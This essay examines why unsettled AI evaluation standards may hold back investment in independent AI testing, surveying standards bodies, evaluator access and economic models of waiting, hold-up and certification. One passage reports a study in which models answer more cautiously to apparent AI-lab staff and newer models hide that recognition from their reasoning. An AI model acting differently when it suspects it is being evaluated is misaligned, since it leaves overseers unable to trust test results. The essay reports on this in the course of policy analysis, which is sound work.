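# How Unsettled Evaluation Standards Affect Investment in Independent AI Testing

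## Third-party AI testing and the standards it lacks

Third-party AI testing is done by an organisation, called an evaluator, that neither makes nor buys the AI system it tests. Some evaluators are nonprofits that test the most capable models for dangerous abilities. Others are firms that check whether a company's chatbot or claims-handling software works as promised. Several governments also run their own testing institutes.

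Third-party AI testing is a young field, and it took on a lot of responsibility in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to verify a slowdown in development. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) points out, however, that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. On 29 September six large AI companies signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, an outside auditor or evaluator should assess whether each company's safety controls work. Evaluators need computers, software and trained people for this work, and somebody has to pay for them before anyone has agreed what a sound test is.

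### One engagement, from worry to report

A testing engagement usually starts with something the client is afraid of. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, describes an automotive client worried that an AI system would distract drivers. No existing test covered that, so her team had to invent one. Scoping turns the fear into something measurable. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and their testing institutes, recommends first writing down why the test is happening, then defining exactly what it measures, and then picking tests and checking each one. The checks include whether the questions are so easy that all strong models score alike and whether the model could have seen the answers in training.

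Evaluators' access to models varies in depth and timing. With the shallowest access, an evaluator sends the model questions over the same kind of connection that customers use and reads the replies. Deeper access includes the model's written reasoning, its weights (the numbers it learned in training), incident reports, and conversations with staff. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since some of the worst failures could happen while a company is using a model internally, long before the public sees it. Apollo is itself an evaluator and gains from deeper access, but its point about timing seems right.

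Then the evaluator sets a protocol that specifies the questions, their wording, the number of runs, and the scoring method. It also tries to draw out the model's best performance, a step called capability elicitation, because a poorly written prompt can make a dangerous model look harmless. If a second AI model grades the answers, the evaluator compares a sample of its grades with human ones.

Some third-party reviews involve no new tests. In May 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, including unpublished material, and published its finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

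The terms of the contract start to constrain testers when they publish. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote a private report for each company before publishing a joint one. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control.

### Testing, audit, certification, accreditation

In first-party testing, the maker tests its own product. If the maker then declares that the product meets a standard, that is self-certification. In second-party testing, the buyer tests the product, and in third-party testing, a body that is neither maker nor buyer does. AI developers still do most of their safety testing themselves. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes internal teams that assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, with outsiders confirming or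 supplementing their work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* is more critical, saying that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they chose.

A test produces a measurement. An audit is an outside check of whether a company does what a law, a standard or its own published policy requires, and an auditor can complete one without running the model. Certification is a written statement by an outside body that a product, process or person meets a standard. Accreditation is official recognition that a tester or certifier is competent and impartial. Assurance is the industry's term for all of these activities.

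People in the field do not use these terms consistently. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN complained to Fathom that "AI audit" might mean either a review of a company's governance or a test for biased outcomes. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* found a similar range of meanings in recent policy proposals, from audits of particular uses to a government body that approves systems before release. Investors who hear that "third-party assessment" is coming therefore learn little about what to build.

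### Four layers of standards

An evaluation standard is an agreed document that fixes how to test, what counts as passing, or who is competent to test. Since evaluators also depend on what developers let them see and say, complaints about missing standards can be about any of four things:

1. how to measure;
2. what result is good enough;
3. who is competent to test;
4. what access and reporting an evaluator is owed.

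Measurement has the most published guidance. The US standards agency, NIST, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It is a voluntary guide under which organisations should measure their AI risks, largely by methods they choose. NIST later issued draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests (a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). The International Network's document of July 2026 builds on that draft and is aimed at third-party evaluators. It is sensible and detailed, but it excludes much of the work that evaluators of the strongest models do. It leaves out red-teaming (attacking a system to find where it breaks), tests of AI agents, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of whether a model helps people do harm, as well as how to build a new test and how to interpret the results.

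None of this guidance is binding, though the European Union comes closest to a binding rule. Developers who sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI must show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible, but signing is voluntary and the requirement doesn't include a procedure for achieving either quality. The harmonised standards that should supply technical detail for the EU's AI Act are late. NIST's "Zero Draft" project is meant to speed up formal standards, and *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts it among the efforts to build on.

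There is very little guidance on what test result is good enough. Chowdhury says she works out with the client what "good" means in every engagement. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says there is no hard standard for what counts as sufficient testing or a sufficient safety score. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, write danger thresholds into their own safety policies.

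Companies can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, but it covers a company's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and risk reviews. A company can hold the certificate even if no outsider has ever tested its model. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, goes further because certification involves technical tests that are repeated every quarter. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reports that the American accountants' institute now offers AIUC-1 together with SOC 2, the accountants' established examination of a firm's data controls. Companies buy AIUC-1 certification because their customers ask for it, and no general law requires it.

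Competence standards cover only some assessors. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, which gives people who audit management systems a route to accreditation, but people who test models have no equivalent. The EU's AI Office held a workshop on the subject, but the resulting report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, is not a rule. Desai observes that the White House accord leaves open who may conduct an assessment and what independence requires. Her firm sells accredited assessments and would benefit if accreditation became mandatory, but nothing in Mascellino's account of the two-page text contradicts her. Brown sympathizes with clients, who "can't really tell who's legitimate".

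The rules on access and reporting are the newest. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency. STREAM, as METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes it, covers the information companies should share to show that their evaluations are rigorous, so far only for chemical and biological weapons. Both are voluntary. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, cites early adopters of AEF-1 and calls for terms of this kind to be codified and enforced. Two months later OpenAI, explaining the limits of its new programme for outside assessors, said there were currently no standards for such arrangements, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A standard and a list of conditions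 had already been published, but OpenAI had not agreed to be bound by either, and a standard settles little when the company that controls access can ignore it.

AEF-1 also has critics who think it is too weak. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds that the AEF-1 checklist covers staff who work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, but not staff who have just left the developer or are negotiating a job there. He notes that in one assessment of Anthropic, an evaluator was in talks with the company about a job and the recorded answer was still "No".

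The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission legal power to examine general-purpose models, and mentions access through software interfaces and source code. Draft rules that the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, reviewed in April would extend this access to weights, hosting infrastructure and whatever the developer's own employees can see. The power belongs to the Commission, so an evaluator working under a private contract gets only the access that the contract grants.

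### Why AI is hard to standardise

Part of the delay is ordinary, and part comes from the AI systems being tested. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs, so a single pass proves little. If an agent leaks a customer's data in 1% of runs, and the runs are independent, a 20-run test will miss the fault about 82% of the time (0.99 to the power of 20). An evaluator would need roughly 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A standard that didn't specify the number of runs would therefore leave the bar for passing undefined. Agents add to the problem because the evaluator has to judge a whole chain of decisions, and Brown says repeatable tests of them are very difficult.

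Developers also update their models often, so a system that passed last month may behave differently today. A toaster's certificate holds while its design stays the same, but for an AI system somebody has to decide which changes count as a new product and how soon to test again.

Standards are also hard to write because one model can be used for customer service, clinical advice and loan decisions. Chowdhury says that selling the same product to under-18s instead of adults completely changes the evaluation. A standard general enough to cover every use will probably be vague, while writing a separate one for each use would require many committees.

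Testing is also difficult because models respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. In an August 2026 experiment reported by Krywko, the nonprofit lab Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied the identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to apparent employees of AI labs. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones do not, which makes the effect harder to spot. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says the field does not really know how to solve this. Without a known solution, a committee would struggle to write one into a standard.

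### What an investor would lose

Testing capacity consists of the laboratories, software tools and trained staff available for third-party testing. A change of standard would affect these unequally. An AI testing laboratory is mostly computing power and isolated systems where an agent can misbehave without reaching the internet. Evaluators can rent the computing power and stop when they no longer need it. An evaluator embedded in a developer may hardly need a laboratory, since it works on the developer's systems.

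Investment in testing tools is at risk when rules change, and the risk depends on how closely a tool is tied to one rule. General-purpose software for running tests, such as the open-source package Inspect, would remain useful under almost any new rule. A bank of tasks and scoring guides written for one particular rule would not, and the money spent on it could not be recovered if that rule were dropped. Staff fall in between, because their general testing skills remain useful but their training in a single scheme's procedures loses its value when the scheme ends.

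Testing tools also become outdated as models improve, even when standards don't change. In late 2025, METR reported that most of the tasks behind its best-known measurement took human contractors eight hours or less, that frontier models could already complete many of them, and that it was building longer ones. Any estimate of how much unsettled standards shorten a test suite's useful life has to exclude the effect of improving models.

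### Two kinds of evaluator

Only a handful of companies develop the frontier models that evaluators test, and those companies control access to them. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that have also supplied model access and computing credits, but it asks donors for money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. Government institutes are publicly funded, but they also need developers' consent for access. The US institute, for example, tests models from five developers under voluntary agreements.

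Firms such as Schellman, A-LIGN and BABL AI operate in a more conventional market. Their customers are companies that use AI in their business or sell it to other businesses, and that want something to show to customers, insurers or regulators. A recognised standard is close to being the product these firms sell. A donor-funded nonprofit testing whether a model could sabotage its developer can do useful work without one. Unsettled standards might therefore hold back the commercial firms while barely affecting such nonprofits.

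### The question and its rivals

The lack of agreed evaluation standards may hold back investment in testing capacity, because anyone who builds it now has to guess what the rules will require and may have to rebuild later. There are at least five other possible explanations for the low investment.

- Demand may be weak. The White House accord created no legal duty, so a signatory that hires no evaluator breaks no law.
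- Access may be too poor for the work to be worth funding. OpenAI's assessors cannot read its internal messaging system, NPR reported, and those from Apollo must bring the company in before any substantive talk with an employee it has not approved in advance, although they can ask for more approvals.
- Skills may be scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team has to mirror the development team role for role.
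- Buyers and the public may doubt evaluators' independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces ties of money and personnel between the forum's members and the AI industry.
- Liability is open. Nobody has settled who pays when a system passes an evaluation and later causes harm, and Fathom argues that this discourages firms from entering. Experts at a workshop that Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes asked for legal protections as well as standard practices.

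If missing standards are the main obstacle to investment, a credible standard should attract funding even while buying a test remains voluntary. If weak demand is the main obstacle, a standard would change little, and a mandate (a legal duty to buy an outside test or audit) would bring investment even if the methods were unfinished. Poor access and scarce staff could persist in both cases. Missing standards can also look like weak demand from the outside, because buyers who cannot tell a good test from a bad one have less reason to pay for either.

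## The theory of investing before standards are settled

Business schools teach that an investment is worth making if its expected earnings, discounted to today's money, exceed its cost. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) shows that this rule gives wrong answers when investors cannot recover their money (a sunk cost) and can postpone the decision. Both conditions hold for an evaluator considering building a laboratory before anyone has decided what a sound AI test is.

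### The value of waiting

Pindyck's example is a widget factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal odds. At a 10% discount rate, building now is worth $300 after costs, so it passes the standard net present value test. But a firm that waits a year can build only if the price rises, and that plan is worth $386. The extra $86 is the value of waiting, which is the gain from delaying an investment that can't be recovered until an uncertainty is resolved. Building now would be the better plan only if the factory cost less than $642.

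The economist Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, had already put the idea as a rule. According to Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, an investor should commit now only if delay costs more than the chance that new information will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. For a project with one good and one bad outcome, where delay simply postpones everything by a year, the rule becomes:

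Build now if r/(1 + r) × p × (G − I) > (1 − p) × (I − B)

Here I is the cost of building, G and B are the values of future earnings in the good and bad cases (B is less than I), p is the probability of the good case and r is the discount rate. The left side is the cost of receiving the good case's profit a year late. The right side is the expected loss from having built when the news turns out bad.

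Suppose a testing laboratory costs $10m to build, none of it recoverable. In a year, investors will learn whether the law makes testing mandatory and prescribes this laboratory's method. If it does, the laboratory's future earnings are worth $24m, and if not, $4m. The odds are equal and the discount rate is 10%. Building now is worth $4m, which is half of $24m plus half of $4m, less the $10m. An investor who waits spends nothing in the bad case and makes $14m in the good one, so waiting is worth half of $14m discounted by a year, or $6.36m. Investors therefore wait, even though building now would make an average profit of $4m. In the formula, a year's delay costs $0.64m and the expected loss from building too early is $3m.

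Maoz, in *More on Bernanke's “Bad News Principle”*, prefers to describe the choice as one between earnings and building costs. In these terms, the investor who waits gives up $3.09m of expected earnings and saves $5.45m of expected building costs, which leads to the same answer.

Changing one number at a time shows what would get the laboratory built.

| Change to the example | Build now | Wait for the answer | Better choice |
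|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4m | $6.36m | Wait |
| The mandate is certain | $14m | $12.73m | Build now |
| Opening first brings an extra $3m | $7m | $6.36m | Build now |
| The bad case rises to $8.73m | $6.36m | $6.36m | Equal |
| The good case rises to $76m | $30m | $30m | Equal |
| The answer comes in six years, not one | $4m | $3.95m | Build now |

The bad case has to improve by less than $5m to make the investor indifferent between building now and waiting, while the good case has to improve by $52m. In Bernanke's model, good outcomes have no effect on timing because delay adds a fixed amount to the cost of building. In this example they have a small effect because waiting postpones the good earnings. Either way, forecasts of an enormous market for AI assurance are a poor reason to build early, and protection against the bad case is a much better one.

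The last row follows from Bernanke's passing remark that uncertainty gives investors no reason to wait if nobody expects it to clear up soon. A standards committee that always seems to be a year from a decision may therefore discourage investment more than one that has openly stalled. The EU's harmonised standards for AI seem close to the first case because they are late rather than abandoned.

With the original figures, the laboratory passes the business-school test once the probability of the good case exceeds 30%, but building now is better than waiting only if that probability exceeds about 82%.

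### A settled standard can be bad news

In half of the possible outcomes in this example, the uncertainty ends when the investor learns that too few people want the tests, so the laboratory never opens. Settling a standard removes the reason to wait, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will build a laboratory.

The good case also combines two events, a legal duty to buy tests and the choice of this laboratory's method. The arithmetic is the same whether the duty is certain and the method has a 50% chance of being chosen, or the method is certain to be chosen and the duty has a 50% chance of being imposed. An outsider who sees only an empty site can't tell which uncertainty is holding the investor back. If a committee adopted the laboratory's method but the chance of a legal duty stayed at 50%, the investor would keep waiting.

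Mandates can also be repealed. Rodrik (1989), in *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries*, studied economic reforms that investors feared would not last, and found that this fear works like a tax. The tax is roughly the yearly probability of reversal multiplied by the sunk costs of moving capital in and out. If those costs are three-quarters of the capital, a 10% chance of reversal requires an extra return of 7.5 percentage points a year, or $750,000 a year on a $10m laboratory.

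By Rodrik's arithmetic, a reform that replaces a distorted but stable policy and raises returns by ten percentage points still discourages investment if investors put the chance of reversal above 13.3%. Expectations of reversal can also be self-fulfilling. If evaluators expect lawmakers to drop an audit requirement, they don't hire, and the resulting shortage of auditors gives lawmakers a reason to drop it.

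### Purchase guarantees

A government, or a group of AI developers, could promise to buy a fixed volume of tests at a fixed price whatever the eventual standard requires. To make the laboratory in the example indifferent, this guarantee would have to add $4.73m to the bad case. It would cost the guarantor nothing in the good case, so its expected cost is about $2.36m.

A grant of $2.36m would also get the laboratory built now, but only if it were open for a single year. If investors could still claim it next year, they could wait, and the grant would have to be about $4.33m to get them to build now.

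Guarantees have a cost that the arithmetic omits. In the bad case, the guarantor pays for tests that no law requires, done by a method that the standard may have rejected. This is sensible if the tests are useful anyway, for instance because they catch dangerous behaviour, and wasteful if their only purpose was compliance paperwork. The investor also has to believe the guarantee. Pindyck concludes that stable and credible economic policy may do more for investment than tax incentives or interest rates, and a guarantor who can back out next year offers little stability or credibility.

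Reusable equipment limits the investor's loss in the bad case, even without a guarantee. If the owner could then use the laboratory for other work worth $8.73m, the investor would be indifferent between building and waiting.

### One standard, one customer

Whether equipment is reusable depends partly on who else would pay for it. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate the risk to an equipment owner with a printing press. The owner leases the press to a publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers $1,500 in running costs and $4,000 in fixed costs. Once installed, the press would bring in only $1,000 a day if moved elsewhere, and a second publisher nearby would pay at most $3,500 a day. The first publisher can therefore claim that business is bad and offer a little over $3,500, and the owner would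 earn more by accepting than by refusing. The owner could lose about $2,000 a day this way.

This is the hold-up problem. Klein and colleagues take the name from Victor Goldberg's work on regulation, and they also credit Oliver Williamson's earlier work on opportunism among small numbers of traders after a contract is signed. An owner who expects the problem buys less of the specialised equipment, or none.

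The theory fits frontier model testing fairly well. An evaluator that builds tools around one developer's internal systems can sell them only to that developer, which can then push down the fee. The developer can also restrict access, which is probably the stronger threat, since the evaluator can't earn anything from a test suite without a model to run it on.

If every developer accepted the same kind of test under a common standard, an evaluator pressed by one developer to accept worse terms could take its tools to another. But the evaluator would also depend on whoever writes the standard, because a rewrite would reduce the value of its tools with every customer at once. Which risk matters more depends on how many developers there are and how often the standard changes.

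Klein and colleagues see two main remedies, long-term contracts and common ownership. Newspaper publishers, who must print on time, generally own their presses, while book publishers generally don't because they can send their work to presses anywhere in the United States. Common ownership doesn't work for independent AI testing because an evaluator that belongs to the developer is no longer a third party. The remaining options are contracts, funding from outside the relationship, or a legal right of access.

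Contracts are a weak remedy for this problem. Klein and colleagues point out that it costs too much to write down every contingency, and that even under a clear contract, one side can threaten the other while a lawsuit drags on. It would be hard to draft a clause guaranteeing "adequate access" to a model that doesn't exist yet. In ordinary trade, both sides stay fairly honest because they fear losing future business. When a large developer deals with a small evaluator, that fear mostly constrains the evaluator, which affects how much anyone should trust the results.

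### Everyone waiting for everyone else

So far the investor has been waiting for an outside decision, such as a law or a committee's ruling. But a method can also become the standard because enough people use it, and then investors are waiting to see what other investors do.

Greenstein's *Invisible Hands Versus Invisible Advisors* (1994) surveys the economics of investing before standards are settled, drawing on work by Farrell and Saloner from the mid-1980s. Potential adopters wait until a large share of the others have chosen a standard before spending money they could not recover. A standard that would benefit everyone can fail to be adopted because most potential adopters are only mildly in favour of it, a problem economists call excess inertia.

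Suppose two evaluators could each spend $10m to adopt the same method. If both adopt it, buyers come to trust it and each evaluator's earnings are worth $24m before subtracting the $10m. If only one does, its earnings are worth $4m. Each therefore adopts the method only if it expects the other to, and if neither expects this, both stay out and forgo $28m of joint profit. Nothing forces this wait to end, whereas a legislature eventually votes. With more evaluators, the wait can also end suddenly, since each new adopter makes adoption safer for the next.

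It is doubtful how much of this applies to AI testing. Greenstein finds the problem worst where there are many small buyers and sellers, none with enough at stake to organise the rest. Spulber, in *Unlocking Technology*, argues that coordination among consumers solves it altogether. Evaluators of frontier models are few and already talk to one another through the AI Evaluator Forum, so they could easily agree on a common method if they wanted one. Businesses that buy assurance for a chatbot or a claims system are much more numerous, so excess inertia is more plausible among them.

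A standard with an owner can grow faster, because the owner gains from cutting prices for early customers. But Greenstein warns that rival owners may design incompatible systems to make it expensive for customers to leave. AIUC-1, the private standard for AI agents, could lead commercial buyers to use the same standard. It could also attract competitors, each with its own certificate, and leave buyers about as confused as before.

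### Laboratories, tools and staff

These theories apply very unevenly to the three parts of testing capacity.

Unsettled standards should affect investment in laboratories least, because evaluators can rent most of what they need. Those that buy machines cannot recover all of the money, since Pindyck notes that computers resell for well below their purchase price, even when new. Evaluators gain little from using the same hardware as one another, so excess inertia hardly arises. Embedded evaluators save on laboratories but depend completely on the developer's goodwill. If unsettled standards were the main obstacle, the shortage of laboratories would be surprising.

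Test suites written for one rule or one developer are more exposed to unsettled standards, because waiting is attractive and hold-up is easy. Excess inertia also matters, because buyers can compare two evaluators' scores only if both ran similar tests. Model progress weakens these effects by shortening a suite's useful life. A suite that will last two years has made or lost its money before many standards committees finish, so the standard may arrive too late to affect the return.

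Pindyck counts new workers as a partly irreversible investment because hiring, training and firing are expensive, so an employer unsure of the rules has some reason to wait. But waiting is more harmful when the investment is in staff. A firm that waits for a mandate may find every competitor hiring in the same month, and because training takes time, the early contracts go to firms that already have staff.

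Staff can also hold up the testing firm that trained them. Klein and colleagues observe that a firm can buy a machine but not an employee's skill. A trained evaluator can ask for more money or leave, perhaps for a developer. This would give employers a reason to train too few people even if every standard were final. A recognised qualification might worsen the problem by helping rivals identify trained staff, although it would also give people a reason to pay for their own training.

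### The case for building early

The table included a case in which opening first was worth an extra $3m. Some economists think such gains are large enough to reverse the usual conclusion that uncertainty discourages investment. In *Strategic Growth Options*, Kulatilaka and Perotti (1998) argue that in a market with few competitors, investing early makes a firm better able to exploit later growth. Rivals either stay out or enter but concede market share to the stronger firm. When this advantage is strong, more uncertainty encourages investment, because the early firm gains most if the market turns out to be large.

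In the example, an advantage of this kind would have to be worth $4.73m in the good case, because it pays off only half the time. Pindyck also accepts that a firm should not wait if a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one. The investor in the example should build now if there is more than a 37% chance that a rival would take the whole market during the year of waiting.

Evaluators also have a reason to invest early because they may influence the standard. Greenstein notes that early adopters have a disproportionate say in what a standard becomes. If opening the laboratory this year raised the chance of a favourable decision from 50% to about 62%, the gain would cancel out the value of waiting. An effect of that size doesn't seem far-fetched for an organisation that can show working tests to a committee that has none.

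The chance to influence a standard justifies early investment only if the influence is real and the investing firm benefits from it. An evaluator that publishes its methods may shape the standard, only for a larger accounting firm to sell the resulting tests. That outcome is fine for a nonprofit, but it gives an investor a reason to let somebody else go first. Early builders also risk owning equipment for a method that nobody else adopts.

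### Fixing the wrong method

If uncertainty deters investors, settling the standard quickly should encourage investment, but the people who settle it may not yet know what a good test is.

Greenstein describes how users can become locked in to an early choice because changing it later costs too much. For example, when American engineers considered high-definition television, many observers favoured a format that would work with the colour sets people already owned, even though better pictures were possible without that restriction. The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous example but a weaker one because, as Greenstein acknowledges, Liebowitz and Margolis dispute the evidence that the rival layout was better.

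AI testing could have fixed a standard too early with the METR tasks, which frontier models were outgrowing in late 2025. If a regulator had written them into law that year, laboratories would have had the certainty they wanted, but the test was quickly becoming less able to tell strong models apart. Investment would have risen, and the public would have benefited rather little.

Greenstein complains, however, that economic models treat lock-in as more absolute than it usually is. A committee could first settle matters that change slowly, such as who is competent to test and what access testers are owed, and leave the tasks open to regular revision. That would give investors in staff and general-purpose software most of the certainty they need. Investors in task banks would still face uncertainty, which is probably appropriate.

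Regulators can also benefit from waiting. In *Standards battles and public policy*, Cabral and Kretschmer model two competing standards and find that a very impatient policymaker should support the standard that is ahead, while a very patient one should support the standard that is behind. In some conditions, the best policy is to delay intervening. Delay is reasonable if evidence about the rival methods is accumulating in the meantime.

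In Bernanke's model, the investor learns something each period whether or not anybody builds. This may well not hold in AI testing. A regulator who wants to know which AI tests work depends largely on people running them, and those people may be waiting for the regulator. Both sides can act sensibly and still learn nothing. This seems to be the best argument for funding some laboratories before the standard exists. Their results would help everyone who waited, so no private investor will pay the full value of producing them.

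### What to look for

All of these theories except the one about early entrants are compatible with low investment before a standard exists, so low investment alone is weak evidence for any of them. Their other predictions differ more.

| Theory | What one should observe if it is right |
|---|---|
| Value of waiting | Investors hold detailed plans and build soon after a favourable decision. Rented and reusable assets go ahead in the meantime. |
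| Fear of reversal | Investment follows how durable a mandate looks, and stays low under a strict law that people expect to be repealed. |
| Hold-up | Evaluators avoid tools that suit only one developer, and ask for long contracts or outside money first. |
| Excess inertia | Nothing happens for years despite willing buyers, then adoption jumps when a large group commits, with no change in the law. |
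| First-mover gains | Evaluators build before the standard, offer their methods to committees and enter faster when the stakes are unclear. |
| Premature standardisation | Money arrives after the standard, but the tests miss known problems and their owners resist changing them. |

Weak demand is the hardest explanation to separate from the value of waiting. Investors who had been waiting for a standard would still stay out if they learned from the decision that settled it that nobody would have to buy testing. A lack of new laboratories after a standard is settled therefore doesn't prove that standards were never the obstacle. Investors' plans from before the decision would help to distinguish the two explanations, as would cases in which the standard and the duty to buy were introduced years apart.

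## The theory of what a test result is worth and who pays for it

Even when the rules are clear, an evaluator recovers its investment only if customers will pay more for a good test than for a bad one. This is hard to arrange because most customers can't judge a test any better than they can judge the AI system.

### Why companies buy outside tests

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses second-hand cars to explain why sellers need somebody else to vouch for their goods. Only the owner knows whether a car is any good, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Suppose owners' valuations of their cars are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and buyers would value each car 50% more highly than its owner does. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody pays $1,000.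 At any other price, the cars on offer are also worth less to buyers than the price, so no cars are sold, even though buyers would value every car more than its owner does.

A company with a safe claims-handling system has a similar problem, because a careless competitor also calls its own system safe. An outside test is worth buying if it lets customers tell the two apart, but even a good test is worth nothing to the seller if customers would pay the same for both systems.

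The seller usually pays for the test. Stahl and Strausz (2012) argue in *Certification in Concentrated Markets* that, other things being equal, the seller should commission it, even though this looks like a conflict of interest. The product gets inspected whoever orders the test, but a seller who orders one also signals that it expects to pass. When most developers get tested, customers may suspect that one that refuses expects to fail.

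### Lemons among the evaluators

The quality of a test is also hard to judge. Suppose equal numbers of evaluators offer three kinds of test, each worth more to the buyer than it costs the evaluator. A thorough test costs $100,000 and is worth $130,000, an ordinary one costs $60,000 and is worth $80,000, and a checklist costs $10,000 and is worth $15,000.

But if the reports look alike, buyers will offer only the average value, $75,000. Thorough evaluators would lose $25,000 on every job, so they leave. The average value of the remaining tests is $47,500, which doesn't cover the cost of an ordinary test, so ordinary evaluators leave too. Buyers end up paying $15,000 for checklists. One test of each kind would have created gains of $55,000, and $50,000 of that is lost.

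A thorough evaluator can say that its tests are better, but the checklist firms will say the same about theirs. Without a shared standard, neither can offer evidence that an outsider could check. Improving a test also helps competitors, because it raises the price that buyers are willing to pay all evaluators.

Akerlof lists several institutions that reduce this problem, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. Guarantees are difficult for AI evaluators to offer while liability is unsettled. Brand names help evaluators that are already well known, but not an investor starting a new one. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends something closer to licensing: a framework of required skills, regular checks of competence, public registers of members and published disciplinary outcomes. These measures would make an evaluator's quality easier to see, though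 not necessarily the quality of a particular test.

The example probably fits the commercial market better than frontier testing, because a frontier developer employs many people who can recognise a good test. But the developer often wants a report to show to regulators and the public, who can't tell whether a test is good. In that case, its own expertise gives it little reason to pay for quality.

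### How much a certifier reveals

The discussion so far has assumed that the evaluator reports whatever it finds. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied certifiers that discover a product's quality and then choose what to tell buyers. He found that, in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum, and it still captures a large share of the gains from trade.

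For example, suppose product quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1, buyers would pay exactly what a product's quality is worth, and testing costs the certifier nothing. If the certifier publishes exact scores, its best fee is 0.25. Only the better half of sellers pay it, so the certifier earns an average of 0.125 per seller. Now suppose it gives every product the same certificate, and buyers assume that a product without one is worthless. A certified product sells for 0.5, the average quality, so every seller will pay up to 0.5 for the certificate. The certifier can then earn 0.5 per seller, four times as much. Buyers pay a fair price on average but learn nothing about which products are better, and sellers pay to keep buyers from assuming their products are worthless.

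A certificate that every respectable AI company holds could be very profitable in this way. *Coarse Grades* notes that certifiers in other industries that issue pass/fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep exact test results confidential. They may also withhold the names of products that fail, partly because sellers want to avoid the stigma of rejection (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013, *Fear of Rejection?*).

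Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. The sellers in his model can't improve their products, whereas AI developers can. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) points out that when sellers choose their quality, a certifier has to reveal something to give them a reason to invest in it. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, found that a certifier then raises quality, but not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed.

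### Bribes and the case for few certifiers

In *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, Strausz (2004) asked what stops a certifier from selling false results. In one of his examples, a German laboratory performed 40,000 unreliable tests for mad cow disease, and the government had to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle. In his model, a new seller arrives each period, and the certifier can test the product honestly for a fee or take a bribe for a perfect score. Buyers discover the true quality once they use the product, and they never again trust a certifier that has lied.

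With the numbers from the previous example and a fee of 0.25, an honest certifier earns 0.125 a period. A seller with a bad product gets 0.25 without a certificate and 1 with a perfect score, so it would pay a bribe of up to 0.75, which is six periods of the certifier's honest income. The certifier therefore stays honest only if it discounts future income by less than about 17% a period. If two certifiers share the market equally, each earns half as much, so the same bribe is worth 12 periods of income and the limit falls to about 8%.

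Strausz concludes that honest certification is a natural monopoly. Keeping it honest can require a fee higher than the profit-maximising monopoly fee. A higher fee leaves better products among the uncertified, which raises their price and gives sellers less to gain from a bribe. The same logic explains why makers use an outside certifier instead of building their own reputations. With these numbers, the outside certifier has an advantage once three or more makers take turns, because each report puts the certifier's future income from all of them at risk.

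This conclusion conflicts with Lizzeri's. A single certifier has more to lose by lying, but it also has more freedom to reveal very little. One solution would be to allow only a few certifiers and set a standard for what their reports must disclose.

The threat to a certifier's reputation also weakens the longer the truth takes to come out. A company finds out fairly quickly if its customer-service bot leaks data. Women with certified French breast implants learned only years later that the maker had used industrial silicone. If a model with dangerous abilities passes a test for them, nobody may ever find out.

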